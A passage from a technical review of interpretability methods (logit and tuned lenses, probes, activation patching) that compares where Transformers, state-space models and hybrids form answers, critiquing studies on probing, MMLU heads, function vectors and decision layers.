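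This predicts that in lens readings at the last position, the correct name shouldn't consistently outrank the other two before layer 39, though all three may rise earlier because a name is likely after "gave a necklace to". The correct name could rank first immediately after layer 39 or only after some of the eight layers that follow. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso list how those later layers decode the answer as an open question.

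### Parity and brackets

*Refit the Probe* compares readings and interventions in the same models, using probes instead of a lens. In the parity task, the model reads a string of zeros and ones and tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the bracket task, it tracks how many brackets are open, up to ten. The experiments used pretrained Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, fine-tuned on each task with new input and output layers.

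At every layer, a probe was trained to read the current parity or bracket count. The intervention then removed the probe's direction $\hat w$ from the hidden state $h$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

The table gives the resulting drop in accuracy as a percentage of the model's accuracy above chance. Layers are numbered from 0, so the last layer is 23 in Mamba and 11 in Pythia.

| Model and task | Best probe layer | Probe accuracy | Loss at that layer | Largest loss |
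|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, brackets | 23 | 99.0% | 0.7% | 46.3%, at layer 19 |
| Mamba, parity | 23 | 97.9% | 0.02% | None clearly above random directions |
| Pythia, brackets | 11 | 98.8% | 18.6% | 30.2%, at layer 7 |
| Pythia, parity | 11 | 97.4% | 3.6% | 3.6%, at layer 11 |

In Mamba, the probe reads the bracket count best at layer 23, but removing the probe's direction does the most damage at layer 19. This is possibly because damage at layer 19 can grow in the following layers and spread to later positions through their recurrences, while only the output step follows layer 23. The size of the damage is uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points over four training runs.

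Mamba may use parity even though removing one direction causes only a tiny loss, because the removal doesn't erase parity from the state. In a smaller, four-layer Mamba, a new probe trained on the altered states scored 98.8%, compared with 98.7% before the removal. For example, suppose a state holds two copies of the same value, $(y, y)$. Setting the first copy to zero disables a probe that reads it, but a new probe or the model can still read the second.

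A stronger test removes one direction, trains a new probe on what remains, removes that probe's direction too, and repeats. In Mamba-130M, this procedure removed up to 256 of the state's 768 dimensions. Probe accuracy on parity fell from 98% to 64%, and the model lost 89% of its accuracy above chance. Removing the same number of random directions reduced the model's accuracy above chance by only 1.3%. For brackets, the model lost 71% when the probe directions were removed and 10% when random ones were. So the model depends on the directions from which probes can read these values, although no single one is essential for parity.

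Patching the whole state at one position after layer 22, with one layer still to run, recovered 97.5% of the difference in the correct label's logit for parity and 98.4% for brackets. The complete state almost determines the answer, even though, for parity, removing the probe's direction has practically no effect.

The same caution applies to the logit lens, which reads each token's logit along a single direction. If removing the direction for "Rome" from a middle layer left the output unchanged, the model might still use the answer at that layer, because the state could also contain it in another direction.

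Repeated removal can also overestimate or underestimate what a model needs. In most of the tests on pretrained models, probes still performed above chance after the last removal, so complete removal might have hurt performance more. But in one training run of the four-layer Mamba, removing 23 directions left probes near chance on parity, yet the model still solved the task. The normalization before its output is non-linear, so the model may have used information that a linear probe couldn't read.

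Components with different roles can also show the same readable pattern. In *Detection vs. Execution*, Jiang (2026) studied how Mamba-2 tends to open its memory gates especially strongly at boundary tokens, such as the start of a text. One type of probe found the small group of units that carry out this behaviour but missed a much larger group that shows the same pattern and detects the boundaries. Finding a pattern in one group therefore doesn't establish which other units share it or what they do.

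### Recalled, moved and converted

A small example shows why patching and the lens can pick different layers even when both work perfectly. Suppose a six-layer model completes the Michael Jordan prompt. Layer 2 writes the sport into the state at "Jordan". Layer 4 moves it to "played", but in a format that the unembedding can't read. Layer 5 converts it to the output format. Patching uses the Pelé prompt as before, and the lens reads the Jordan prompt:

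| State after layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching effect at "Jordan" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patching effect at "played" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lens rank of "basketball" at "played" | 900 | 850 | 800 | 40 | 1 | 1 |

Patching at "played" first works after layer 4, but the correct token first ranks top in the logit-lens reading at layer 5. Neither method identifies layer 2, where the model recalled the fact. Patching at "Jordan" already works after layer 1, because layer 2 then retrieves the sport from the patched state. Detecting layer 2's contribution would require blocking its update at "Jordan", as Sharma and colleagues did for Mamba's updates at the subject.

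If layer 4 had written the sport directly in the output format, patching at "played" and the logit lens would both identify layer 4. The two methods are most likely to match when a layer copies a word from the prompt, since it can write the direction that the unembedding assigns to that word. Layer 39 of the 370-million-parameter Mamba would be a good test case. Direct logit attribution would show how much its update raises the logit of the correct name relative to the other two. If the increase is large, the lens should first rank the correct name top at layer 39 or soon after.

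The first top-1 layer can also be too early if the model ranks "basketball" first after "professionally played" regardless of the subject. Applying the lens to the Pelé prompt would reveal this, because "basketball" would also rank first there. It is better to compare patching with the layer where the readings for the two prompts begin to differ than with the first top-1 layer for Jordan alone.

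## Finding an answer in the prompt: Transformers, state-space models and hybrids

The prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played" tests a fact the model learned in training. In the task with Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, the answer is already in the prompt, and the model has to find the right name and bring it to the last position. This gets harder as the prompt gets longer, especially for state-space models, because their memory has a fixed size.

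### A probe for the answer's location

In *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) compared 21 pretrained models: six Transformers, nine state-space models and six hybrids. They counted RWKV-7 and two DeltaNet models, all related recurrent designs, as state-space models. Most of the 21 have one to three billion parameters. The probe averages leave out Qwen2.5-32B, a Transformer far larger than the rest.

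The team used two tasks. In key-value retrieval, the prompt lists 35 pairs of random identifiers and asks for the value of one key. The right pair can be at any of 11 positions, so a random guess at its position is right 9.1% of the time. In the document task, the prompt contains 13 documents and a question, such as who got the first Nobel Prize in physics. The document with the answer can be at any of seven positions, so a random guess at its position is right 14.3% of the time.

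At every layer, the team trained a linear probe on the hidden state of the prompt's last token to predict the position of the right pair or document. They kept all versions of a table or question in the same part of the data, so the probe couldn't score well by recognizing one it had seen in training. They repeated this with five random seeds. When they shuffled the labels as a check, the probes scored at most 9.9% on the first task and 15.1% on the second.

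Accuracy peaked before the output layer in all 42 combinations of model and task, and in 35 of them the peak was between one third and two thirds of the depth. The averages for each family were:

| Probe accuracy | Transformers | State-space models | Hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value, best layer | 94.2% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
| Key-value, last layer | 78.3% | 49.5% | 92.9% |
| Key-value, answer in the middle | 88.2% | 40.7% | 98.2% |
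| Documents, best layer | 68.2% | 43.1% | 60.1% |
| Documents, last layer | 40.9% | 28.9% | 40.4% |
| Documents, answer in the middle | 51.7% | 15.2% | 43.2% |

The rows for answers in the middle also use each model's best layer. When the answer was at the very end of the list or in the last document, all three families averaged over 90%, except that hybrids averaged 87.5% on documents. State-space models fall behind mainly when the answer is in the middle. They scored 15.2% when it was in the middle document, about what guessing would give.

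Hoang and colleagues relate this to how the two designs mix tokens. In one Mamba-2 head, the weights from all tokens before some point to all tokens after it form a matrix whose rank is at most $N$, the number of values stored per channel. The corresponding attention matrix can have a higher rank. In Mamba-2, the weight on an earlier token also shrinks with every step of decay. These limits make it harder to distinguish many earlier items, but they don't explain why the middle is the weakest position, since the first items are even further from the question.

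The families' scores also overlap. RWKV-7 scored 85.4% on key-value retrieval, above GPT-Neo-2.7B's 82.1%, while both DeltaNet models scored about 45%. The fairest comparison is between four models of similar size with the same training text and tokenizer. Their best scores on this task were 99.8% for Pythia-2.8B, 70.7% for Mamba-2.8B, 79.8% for Mamba2-2.7B and 99.9% for Mamba2Attn-2.7B, a version of Mamba-2 with attention in six of its 64 layers.

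In Mamba2Attn, probe accuracy peaked right after layer 37 and made its largest jump, 16 points, at layer 19. Both are among the model's six attention layers. The location can also become readable at a recurrent layer. In RecurrentGemma-2B, another hybrid, accuracy rose by 57.8 points at a single recurrent layer.

### Location and answer token

The probe predicts the answer's position, while a lens reads out the answer token itself. If the key belongs to the twentieth pair and its value begins with the token "7f", the probe has to output position 20 and the lens has to rank "7f" first. Because the identifiers are random, knowing the value doesn't help to predict the position. The probe would therefore perform at chance on a state that contained only "7f", and the lens could not recover "7f" from a state that contained only the position.

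The probe's best layer is therefore not a first top-1 layer, and either could come first. The model might locate the pair and copy the value some layers later. That would fit the fall in the probe's accuracy after its peak, since the location has no further use once the value is copied. But attention could also bring the value and information about its position to the last token in one step. Applying a lens and a probe to the same prompts would show which happens.

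The best layer can also come well after the location first becomes readable. If the probe scores 99.0% after layer 6 and 99.5% after layer 10, the best layer is layer 10. A readable location doesn't guarantee a correct answer, either. Hoang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Gao and colleagues, who found that Transformers can encode where the relevant information is without using it in their output.

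On this task, a logit lens could show the right token for the wrong pair. The values consist of hexadecimal characters, of which there are only 16, so if the tokenizer splits off a single character at the start, some of the 35 values must share their first token. The values would need to have different first tokens to avoid this.

### Peak depth within a family

Four families appear in two sizes. The relative depth of the best probe layer was:

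| Models | Key-value, smaller | Key-value, larger | Documents, smaller | Documents, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B | 0.50 (12/24) | 0.50 (16/32) | 0.38 (9/24) | 0.41 (13/32) |
| Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B | 0.42 (10/24) | 0.47 (15/32) | 0.38 (9/24) | 0.34 (11/32) |
| Mamba 1.4B and 2.8B | 0.56 (27/48) | 0.64 (41/64) | 0.50 (24/48) | 0.56 (36/64) |
| Mamba-2 1.3B and 2.7B | 0.48 (23/48) | 0.41 (26/64) | 0.25 (12/48) | 0.16 (10/64) |

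On key-value retrieval, the peak is relatively later in the larger Pythia and Mamba models, relatively earlier in the larger Mamba-2 and unchanged in GPT-Neo. On the document task, the peak is relatively earlier in the larger Pythia model. Two sizes per family are too few to establish an effect of model size, and the study gives error margins for accuracy but not for the peak layer.

Mamba's peak comes later than Pythia's at both sizes and on both tasks, by 0.13 to 0.22 of the depth. *Refit the Probe* found the same order in its stack experiments with the 1.4-billion-parameter versions of both. But this doesn't seem to be true of state-space models in general, because Mamba-2 peaks earlier than Pythia in three of the four comparisons.

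The family averages also depend on the task. On key-value retrieval, the published peak layers have an average relative depth of 0.44 for Transformers, 0.57 for state-space models and 0.60 for hybrids. On documents, the averages are 0.39, 0.39 and 0.56. These figures exclude Qwen2.5-32B, which peaked at 0.70 on key-value retrieval and 0.86 on documents. Because there are so few models, including it would change the comparison considerably, raising the Transformer averages to 0.48 and 0.47.

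Middle layers are also better for other uses of hidden states. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) used each layer's states as embeddings, which are vectors that represent a whole text for tasks such as classification. On 32 tasks, the best middle layer beat the last layer by an average of 2% to 16%, in Mamba as well as in Transformers such as Pythia. The same group's earlier paper, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), found a gain of at least 2% with Pythia 410M and Mamba 130M. The last layers have to produce the next token rather than describe the text.

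### Compression and smooth paths

One might suspect that state-space models lose the location because they compress their states in late layers. To measure compression, Hoang and colleagues stacked the hidden states of all tokens in a text into a matrix $H$ and calculated its effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which the tokens spread. With $p_k$ as the $k$-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them, it is

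$$\mathrm{eRank}(H) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give only 1.38, since one direction dominates.

Across all 21 models and seven datasets, Transformers kept an average of 87.3% of their highest effective rank at the output, compared with 55.2% for state-space models and 56.1% for hybrids. This drop in rank comes from training, not from recurrence alone. When the team replaced most of the trained weights with random ones, state-space models and hybrids had a much higher rank at the output than Transformers.

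But compression doesn't explain the probe results. On key-value prompts, the two models kept similar shares of their highest effective rank, 10.0% for Mamba2-2.7B and 11.7% for Mamba2Attn-2.7B. Yet the probe's accuracy at the last layer was 55.1% for Mamba2-2.7B and 90.8% for Mamba2Attn-2.7B. Effective rank measures how much the tokens within one text differ from each other. The probe only needs the last token's state to differ between prompts, and a few directions are enough for that.

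The team also measured how smoothly the states change with depth. They calculated how far each layer's state is from the midpoint between the states before and after it, and divided this by the overall spread across layers. A state that moves in equal steps in one direction scores 0. Across all 21 models, the averages were 0.252 for Transformers, 0.208 for state-space models and 0.199 for hybrids. Models with more layers tend to score lower, but among 24-layer models, the state-space models still scored lower (0.244 to 0.263) than the Transformers (0.289 to 0.324).

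State-space models follow smoother paths than Transformers but have lower probe accuracy, while hybrids have both smooth paths and high accuracy. A smooth path here therefore does not show whether the model has located the answer, and it was already weak evidence that GPT-2 refines a guess.

### Prompt length and position under the logit lens

*Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) applied the logit lens to a similar document task. The experiment varied the number of documents and the position of the one with the answer. For each setting, it compared the first layer where the correct token ranked first with the layer from which it stayed first.

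The correct token usually reached first place in the middle or later layers. When the relevant document was in the middle of a long prompt, the token still first got there at roughly the same depth but needed many more layers to settle. The gap between the layer where it first reached first place and the layer where it settled therefore followed a rough inverted U, small when the document came first or last and large in between. Accuracy followed the opposite pattern and was lowest when the document was in the middle.

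Suppose the correct token first reaches the top rank at layer 20 whether the document comes first or in the middle, but stays there from layer 22 when the document comes first and from layer 28 when it is in the middle. Someone who measured only the first top-1 layer would conclude that position has no effect, but the saturation layer would be six layers later for the document in the middle.

Kongmanee interprets the larger gap as a need for more refinement, but competition between documents could also produce it. If another document suggests a plausible wrong answer, that answer may rank first for a few layers before the correct one returns to the top. The gap is also defined only for questions the model ends up answering correctly. There are fewer of these when the document with the answer is in the middle, so the averages for different positions may cover different questions.

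The result is preliminary. The paper presents it as curves averaged over ten runs and doesn't clearly identify the model used for the document questions, though it names GPT-2 for an example sentence. The experiment would be worth repeating on several named models, including a state-space model, since probing showed that middle positions are especially difficult for that type of model.

### Gathering and aggregating

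How a model finds an answer in the prompt is clearest for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a letter. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, studied this with MMLU, a test with questions from 57 subjects and four options each. They found the same two-step mechanism in Transformers and state-space models:

1. A gather head collects the contents of each option, including its letter, at the option's last token, which is a line break.
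2. An aggregate head in a later layer reads these line breaks from the end of the prompt and gives the most weight to the one for the right option. This brings the letter to the last position.

Researchers at DeepMind had described both kinds of head in 2023 in Chinchilla, a Transformer with 70 billion parameters. To locate them, Bick and colleagues removed layers one by one from the end of each model and tested what remained. Scores on MMLU stayed stable through many removals, then dropped sharply with the removal of one more layer.

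They next removed individual layers from the shortest model that still did well, and found that its last two layers were both essential. These were layers 16 and 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 35 and 36 of 64 in Falcon-Mamba-7B (counting from 0). Layers 16 and 17 were also the essential ones in Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B.

Removing the last layers and applying the output step to the remaining state is the same operation as the logit lens, so the experiment also shows where the correct letter becomes readable through the lens. This happens after layer 18 of 32 in Llama and layer 37 of 64 in Falcon-Mamba, at relative depths of 0.56 and 0.58. This is the closest available match between a Transformer and an independently trained state-space model. However, the comparison covers only one model of each kind, and it ranks only four letters, so it doesn't show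 at which layer the correct letter first ranks top in the whole vocabulary. Llamba's agreement with Llama adds little evidence, because Llamba was distilled from Llama.

The team then kept only a few heads in the last two layers of each shortened model. They kept one gather and one aggregate head in Llama, one and two in Llamba, and four channels of each kind in Falcon-Mamba. Removing them gave the following MMLU scores, where guessing gives 25%:

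| Kept in the last two layers | Llama-3.1-8B | Llamba-8B | Falcon-Mamba-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and aggregate heads | 66.3% | 58.9% | 52.3% |
| Aggregate heads only | 24.4% | 42.2% | 35.9% |
| Gather heads only | 25.6% | 38.0% | 39.4% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 29.8% | 25.0% |

In Llama, either head is useless without the other. The state-space models keep part of their score with only one kind of head, so they must have another, weaker way to get the letter to the end. When the team also restricted the remaining heads to the connections the mechanism needs, the scores didn't fall, which suggests those connections are enough.

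Scores on tests that need knowledge but don't involve choosing an answer letter stayed between 37% and 39% in every case, compared with about 69% for the full Llama model. Bick and colleagues conclude that a model can do well on MMLU with limited knowledge. Alternatively, the state after layer 17 may already contain the knowledge in a form that the output step can't read. The knowledge tests score whole answers written out in words, which may depend on later layers to convert that knowledge. The high MMLU score requires the model to know which option is right by layer 17.

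The heads also matter less in the complete model. The full Llama model correctly looked up a number in a list of 20 words in 85.6% of cases. Removing the gather head lowered this to 76%, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 62%. So other heads can do part of the same work, at least in this task. A separate ranking orders heads by how much removing them damages this kind of lookup, and its top nine are in layers 8 to 15. But the ranking may be incomplete, because it lists no head numbered above 23 even though each layer has 32 heads.

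### Why a few attention layers help so much

Aggregate heads in Mamba models also put weight on tokens near the correct line break, but they distinguish less sharply between options. Suppose an aggregate head gives the correct option a weight of 0.85 and each of the other three 0.05, and that the logit of each option's letter rises by that option's weight. The correct letter then gains a lead of 0.8. With weights of 0.4 and 0.2, the lead is only 0.2, so the model needs four such heads to reach 0.8.

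This fits the larger number of heads in the state-space models and the effect of removing many heads from complete models. Bick and colleagues disabled the 20 heads that had mattered most for word lookup. The MMLU score fell from 68.1% to 38.1% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 60.7% to 59.0% in Llamba-8B. They attribute the small drop to lookup being spread across many weak heads. It could also mean that testing one head at a time doesn't identify the important heads in Llamba, since the other heads can compensate when one is removed.

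The next experiment tested the aggregate step directly. The researchers built a version of Llamba by training each layer separately to imitate the corresponding Llama layer. It scored 64% on the knowledge tests, compared with Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with 67%. They then restored one original Llama layer at a time. Most of these changes had little effect or lowered the MMLU score, but restoring layer 17 raised it to 50%. Restoring only attention head 24 in that layer gave 44%, and adding head 27 gave 50%.

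Hybrids seem to learn during training to use attention for the aggregate step. In Zamba2-7B, which consists mostly of Mamba-2 layers, blocking what nine attention heads in layers 47 and 59 read at the last token lowered the MMLU score from 64.3% to 34.9%, while knowledge scores stayed at about 70%. The unchanged Mamba-2 layers couldn't make up for the blocked heads.

Lens readings of hybrids need a record of each layer's type as well as its number. If the correct token can reach the last position only through an attention layer, the first layer where it ranks top-1 will tend to fall at or after an attention layer. Two hybrids could then differ in this depth only because their designers placed attention at different layers.

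### Vectors that carry the task

A prompt can also show the task by example, as in "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:". The model has to infer that the task is to name the capital, then retrieve "Lima". Earlier research on Transformers found that some attention heads write a function vector, which encodes the task the examples share. Adding this vector to the hidden state can make a model perform the task without any examples.

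In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) looked for such vectors in two Transformers, Mamba-1.4B, Mamba2-1.3B and two hybrids. For each head, they averaged the output at the last token over prompts with correct examples. They then inserted this average into prompts with scrambled examples and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose. They ranked the heads by this increase and added the averages from the top 2% to 20% to prompts without examples.

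On tasks that require stored knowledge, such as capitals and currencies, this improved the Transformers, Mamba and the hybrids, but had almost no effect on Mamba-2. Yet replacing the output of the same Mamba-2 heads with an average over all tasks hurt performance about as much as in the other models. The researchers infer that these heads are important in Mamba-2 for some other reason, and suggest that its heads may be too small to hold a whole task. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers treated each Mamba layer as a single head, whereas a Mamba-2 layer has many, so a task vector spread across a layer would be split up only in Mamba-2.

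In both hybrids, the effective heads were mainly in the attention parts. Zamba2-1.2B alternates attention and Mamba-2 layers in blocks, while Hymba-1.5B runs attention and Mamba side by side in each layer. Adding vectors to the Mamba parts alone helped only slightly. In Hymba, however, adding them to attention alone helped less than adding them to both.

Function vectors were much less useful on tasks that require understanding a passage in the prompt, such as judging its sentiment. Except in Mamba, the heads that mattered for these tasks were also mostly different from those that mattered for recalling stored knowledge. So even within one model, results from prompts about capitals may not apply to prompts that contain the answer.

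A function vector for capitals is the same whether the prompt ends in "Peru" or "Kenya", so it can't contain the answer. The logit lens could therefore show no sign of "Lima" at a layer where the model has already identified the task. When the researchers added the vectors one layer at a time, the middle or later layers tended to give the largest improvement, but in Transformers these weren't always the layers with the highest-ranked heads.

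## Easy and hard predictions within one model

Even in ordinary text, correct tokens first appear at different layers of a model. When Balogh ran GPT-2 Small over Wikipedia, between 1% and 6% of all tokens first reached the top rank at each of the twelve layers. Gupta and colleagues studied which tokens appear early or late, comparing common and rare tokens, parts of speech, facts and multiple-choice answers.

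They used GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, and Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 each. For all four, they used the tuned lenses that Belrose and colleagues had published. The inputs were English Wikipedia passages, cut off at a random word and ranging from two words to several sentences. After each layer, they recorded which token the lens ranked first.

### Frequent tokens lead in early layers

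The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of Wikipedia's text, and tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent make up 35–40%. In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens in more than 75% of cases after the first layer and in 33% at the output. The top prediction was a token outside the 1,000 most frequent in about 10% of cases in early layers and about four times as often at the output. The other three models showed a similar trend.

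Most of these early top-ranked tokens are later replaced. In Pythia-6.9B, about 80% of the frequent tokens that ranked first after layer 1 had lost first place by the output, as had nearly all of the rare ones. In the first version of their paper, from October 2025, Gupta and colleagues give a summary figure of more than 70% for frequent tokens. The March 2026 revision gives more than 80% in one place and 60–80% in another.

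The team calls this pattern "guess-then-refine". Early layers have gathered little context, so the best available guess is a common word, which later layers replace with something more suitable. The high replacement rate doesn't show that later layers build on the guess, because the rate would be at least as high if they ignored it. However, 20% of the early guesses survive. "The" makes up 4–5% of the text, so a fixed guess of "the" would survive only about one time in twenty, or somewhat more often if the model's top predictions favour common words. The early readings therefore probably reflect some context already.

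### Do the frequent tokens come from the model or the lens?

With the logit lens, frequent tokens no longer dominate the early layers, where most top-ranked tokens come from outside the 1,000 most frequent. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing on early states, and they point out that tens of thousands of tokens fall outside the top 1,000. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a token picked at random would fall outside it 98% of the time, so the logit-lens result is close to what noise would produce. This is a good reason to distrust the logit lens in early layers, but it doesn't show that the tuned lens is right.

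The tuned lens could produce frequent tokens by itself. If the state after layer 1 contained nothing that an affine map could use, a lens trained to match the model's output could do no better than give the same average distribution at every position, and a word like "the" would always rank first. The lens's added vector could produce such a distribution, at least approximately, without using the state. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, used a similar fact to speed up training. They set the constant term of a model's output layer to the logarithm of each token's frequency, so the model had these frequencies from the start of training.

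Gupta and colleagues give three reasons for trusting the tuned lens. First, they averaged each token's probability over many passages and found that the lens's averages in early layers of Pythia-6.9B matched those of the final output. They conclude that the lens doesn't give frequent tokens extra probability. However, training makes such a match likely whatever the state contains. For an idealized lens with an adjustable constant $c_v$ in each token's logit, the loss can be at its minimum only if

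$$\frac{\partial}{\partial c_v}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(p\,\|\,q_\ell)\big] = \mathbb{E}[q_\ell(v)] - \mathbb{E}[p(v)] = 0$$

Here $p$ is the model's output and $q_\ell$ is the lens reading, so the two averages must be equal. The real lens has fewer adjustable constants than there are tokens, but its training still pushes the averages toward equality.

A lens can also match the model's average probabilities but rank different tokens first. Suppose the model's output gives "the" a probability of 50% at one position out of ten and 0% at the other nine. The average is 5%, and "the" ranks first once. A lens that gave "the" 5% at all ten positions, and every other token less, would have the same average but rank "the" first all ten times.

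The second argument is that the team trained the lenses for all layers with the same loss, yet frequent tokens dominate only in early layers. This rules out a lens that favours frequent tokens regardless of its input. But a lens that predicts frequent tokens only when it can extract little information from the state could still produce this pattern, because it can extract more from later states.

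For the third argument, the team retrained the lenses for Pythia-6.9B after reducing the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000, as if it were a much rarer word. "The" was still the second most common top-ranked token in early layers. This is the best of the three checks, because a lens that had only learned average frequencies should now rank "the" far lower. But the published result covers one token in one model, and tokens with similar unembedding columns tend to rise together. The other common words kept their full weight in the loss, so a correction that raises "a" or "his" could also raise "the".

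The controls therefore make an artefact of training less likely but don't exclude it. One could train a lens on states paired with outputs from unrelated positions to see what it predicts when the state has no bearing on the output. To test whether the model itself promotes "the" early, one could remove the directions the lens uses for "the" from an early state and see whether the model's final probability for it falls. Without such tests, the safest conclusion is that an affine map can extract little from Pythia's first layers beyond which words are common.

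### Function words and content words

The comparison of parts of speech used 100,000 passages per model and category and tracked each model's final prediction. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20. Prepositions and punctuation also reached it early.

If the lens defaults to frequent words, this difference is partly automatic, because "the" then ranks first from the start wherever it is also the final prediction. The saturation layer has the same problem, since it is just as early if "the" stays first. However, Gupta and colleagues found the same order when they used the last time a token crossed each rank instead of the first.

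They also counted how often the top token at a middle layer matched the final one. At layer 10, a match was almost twice as likely for function words and punctuation as for content words. They present this as validation, but it isn't an independent test because the readings again come from the tuned lens. A better measure would subtract how often "the" is the top token at positions where the model's final prediction is something else.

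### Facts with several tokens

The team next used questions from MQuAKE, a collection of facts, and kept only cases that the model answered correctly. The first token of a longer answer appeared latest:

| Answer token | Pythia-6.9B, first top-1 layer |
|---|---|
| Only token of a one-token answer | about 15 |
| First of three tokens | about 27 |
| Second of three tokens | about 20 |
| Third of three tokens | about 12 |

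In Llama3-8B, one-token answers appeared around layer 20 and the first tokens of longer answers around layer 25. Later tokens in an answer appear at earlier layers because the tokens before them make them easier to predict. After "The Statue of Liberty is located in New York", the word "City" is a likely continuation even without knowing where the statue is. The averages also cover different questions. For Pythia's two-token answers, the first-token average uses 353 prompts and the second-token average uses 2,085.

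It is less clear why the first token of a longer answer should appear later than a one-token answer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has to anticipate the tokens that follow. But names that need several tokens also tend to be rarer, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that rare tokens converge later. When the models recalled a wrong fact, multi-token answers did not need more layers than one-token answers. Gupta and colleagues suggest that recalling a wrong fact takes less effort. Even so, anticipation does not easily explain this result, because a wrong three-token name would need just as much anticipation as a right one.

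### Questions that take longer to learn

Belrose and colleagues compared the layer where a prediction settles, the saturation layer, with an independent measure of difficulty. They ran 143 training checkpoints of Pythia 12B on multiple-choice tasks and measured each question's difficulty by the training step after which the model's answer no longer changed. They then used the lens on the finished model to find the saturation layer for each question.

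Predictions tended to settle at later layers on questions that took the model longer to learn. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation was positive on all eleven tasks reported, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. The logit lens gave a lower correlation on eight of them and a negative one on two.

The measure doesn't always reflect how hard it is to find the right answer. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions with four options, the correlation was 0.50 even though the model got only 21.4% right, which is below chance. An early saturation layer there might just mean that the model tends to pick the same option whatever the question.

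### Finding the valid options

For tasks with fixed answers, Gupta and colleagues gave each model four solved examples and then a question. On MMLU questions in Pythia-6.9B, the letters A to D rose to the top ranks within the first half of the layers, then kept swapping places in the later layers. When the task was to classify a sentence as positive or negative, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer. The team describes the second half of the layers as reasoning between the options, but the letters would also keep swapping if the model had not learned the answer.

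An activation-patching experiment supports the first step without using the lens. The researchers copied the state at the answer position from a sentiment question into an MMLU question, one layer at a time. When they patched an early layer, Pythia still answered with a letter, presumably because later layers could attend to the MMLU prompt again. When they patched a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". The team counted either word as a sentiment answer, so the result shows when the type of answer becomes fixed, but not when the model chooses between the options.

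The researchers used the lens to predict the changeover by finding the first layer where the valid options filled the top ranks, such as A to D in the top four. This worked well in three of the four models. In Llama3-8B, the predicted layer was too late because tokens such as "neutral" and lower-case letters held some of the top ranks, although the model had already identified roughly the right kind of answer.

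### The hard decision layer

*The Hard Decision Layer* ranks only the answer letters, which leaves out the search for valid options. It applies the logit lens to the last position of prompts that end in an opening bracket, so the next token should be a letter. It uses 100 four-option questions from each of four datasets.

For each layer $\ell$, the study calculated $\bar r_\ell$, the average rank of the option that the model finally chose. The hard decision layer is the one with the largest improvement:

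$$\ell_{\text{HDL}} = \arg\max_\ell\,\big(\bar r_{\ell-1} - \bar r_\ell\big)$$

A random rank among four options would average 2.5. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the results were:

| Model | Hard decision layer | Average rank one layer before, and at the layer | Average accuracy over the layers before | Average accuracy from that layer on | Accuracy at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
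| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 2.42, then 1.01 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 2.54, then 1.52 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 2.45, then 1.73 | 30% | 56% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 1.97, then 1.36 | 45% | 68% | 76% |

The name "hard decision" fits Qwen, where an average rank of 1.01 over 100 questions means that the final choice already ranked first in all but one. In Llama, an average of 1.52 means that another option still led in at least 17% of questions and possibly as many as 52%. The ranking changes most at this layer but keeps changing in later ones. The gap between 63% and 80% on CommonsenseQA makes it doubtful that one could remove up to 44% of Llama's layers with little loss on multiple-choice tasks, as the study suggests.

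The layer was the same on all four datasets for Qwen and Mistral. For Llama and Granite, it was the same on three datasets but later on SuperGPQA's graduate-level questions, moving from layer 18 to layer 23 in Llama and from layer 32 to layer 33 in Granite. Llama's final accuracy on these questions was only 32%, so there was little sign of a correct decision to locate.

The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on thousands of similar questions, changed the number of options to three or five, and replaced the letters with Arabic or Roman numerals. The layer stayed the same, except that Llama's outlier on SuperGPQA moved back to layer 18 after fine-tuning. They conclude that the layer is a property of the architecture. But these variations changed only the weights or the question. Without patching or removing hidden states, the study can't show that the model makes its choice at that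 layer.

In a brief test on mathematical word problems, Qwen's top token also tended to stabilize around layer 25 in open-ended answers. This is consistent with the spread of depths in ordinary text, since an average curve can level off at layer 25 while individual tokens settle much earlier or later.

### Four options or the whole vocabulary

A letter's probability is the product of two numbers, the total probability of all four letters and the letter's share of that total. For the letter B:

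$$p(\text{B}) = p(\text{A, B, C or D}) \times p(\text{B} \mid \text{A, B, C or D})$$

Ranking only the options depends on the second factor, while ranking the whole vocabulary depends on both. Suppose B is correct and the readings develop like this:

| After layer | All four letters | B's share of the four | B's probability | Best token that isn't an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4% | 25% | 1% | 30% |
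| 18 | 20% | 70% | 14% | 30% |
| 24 | 90% | 70% | 63% | 5% |
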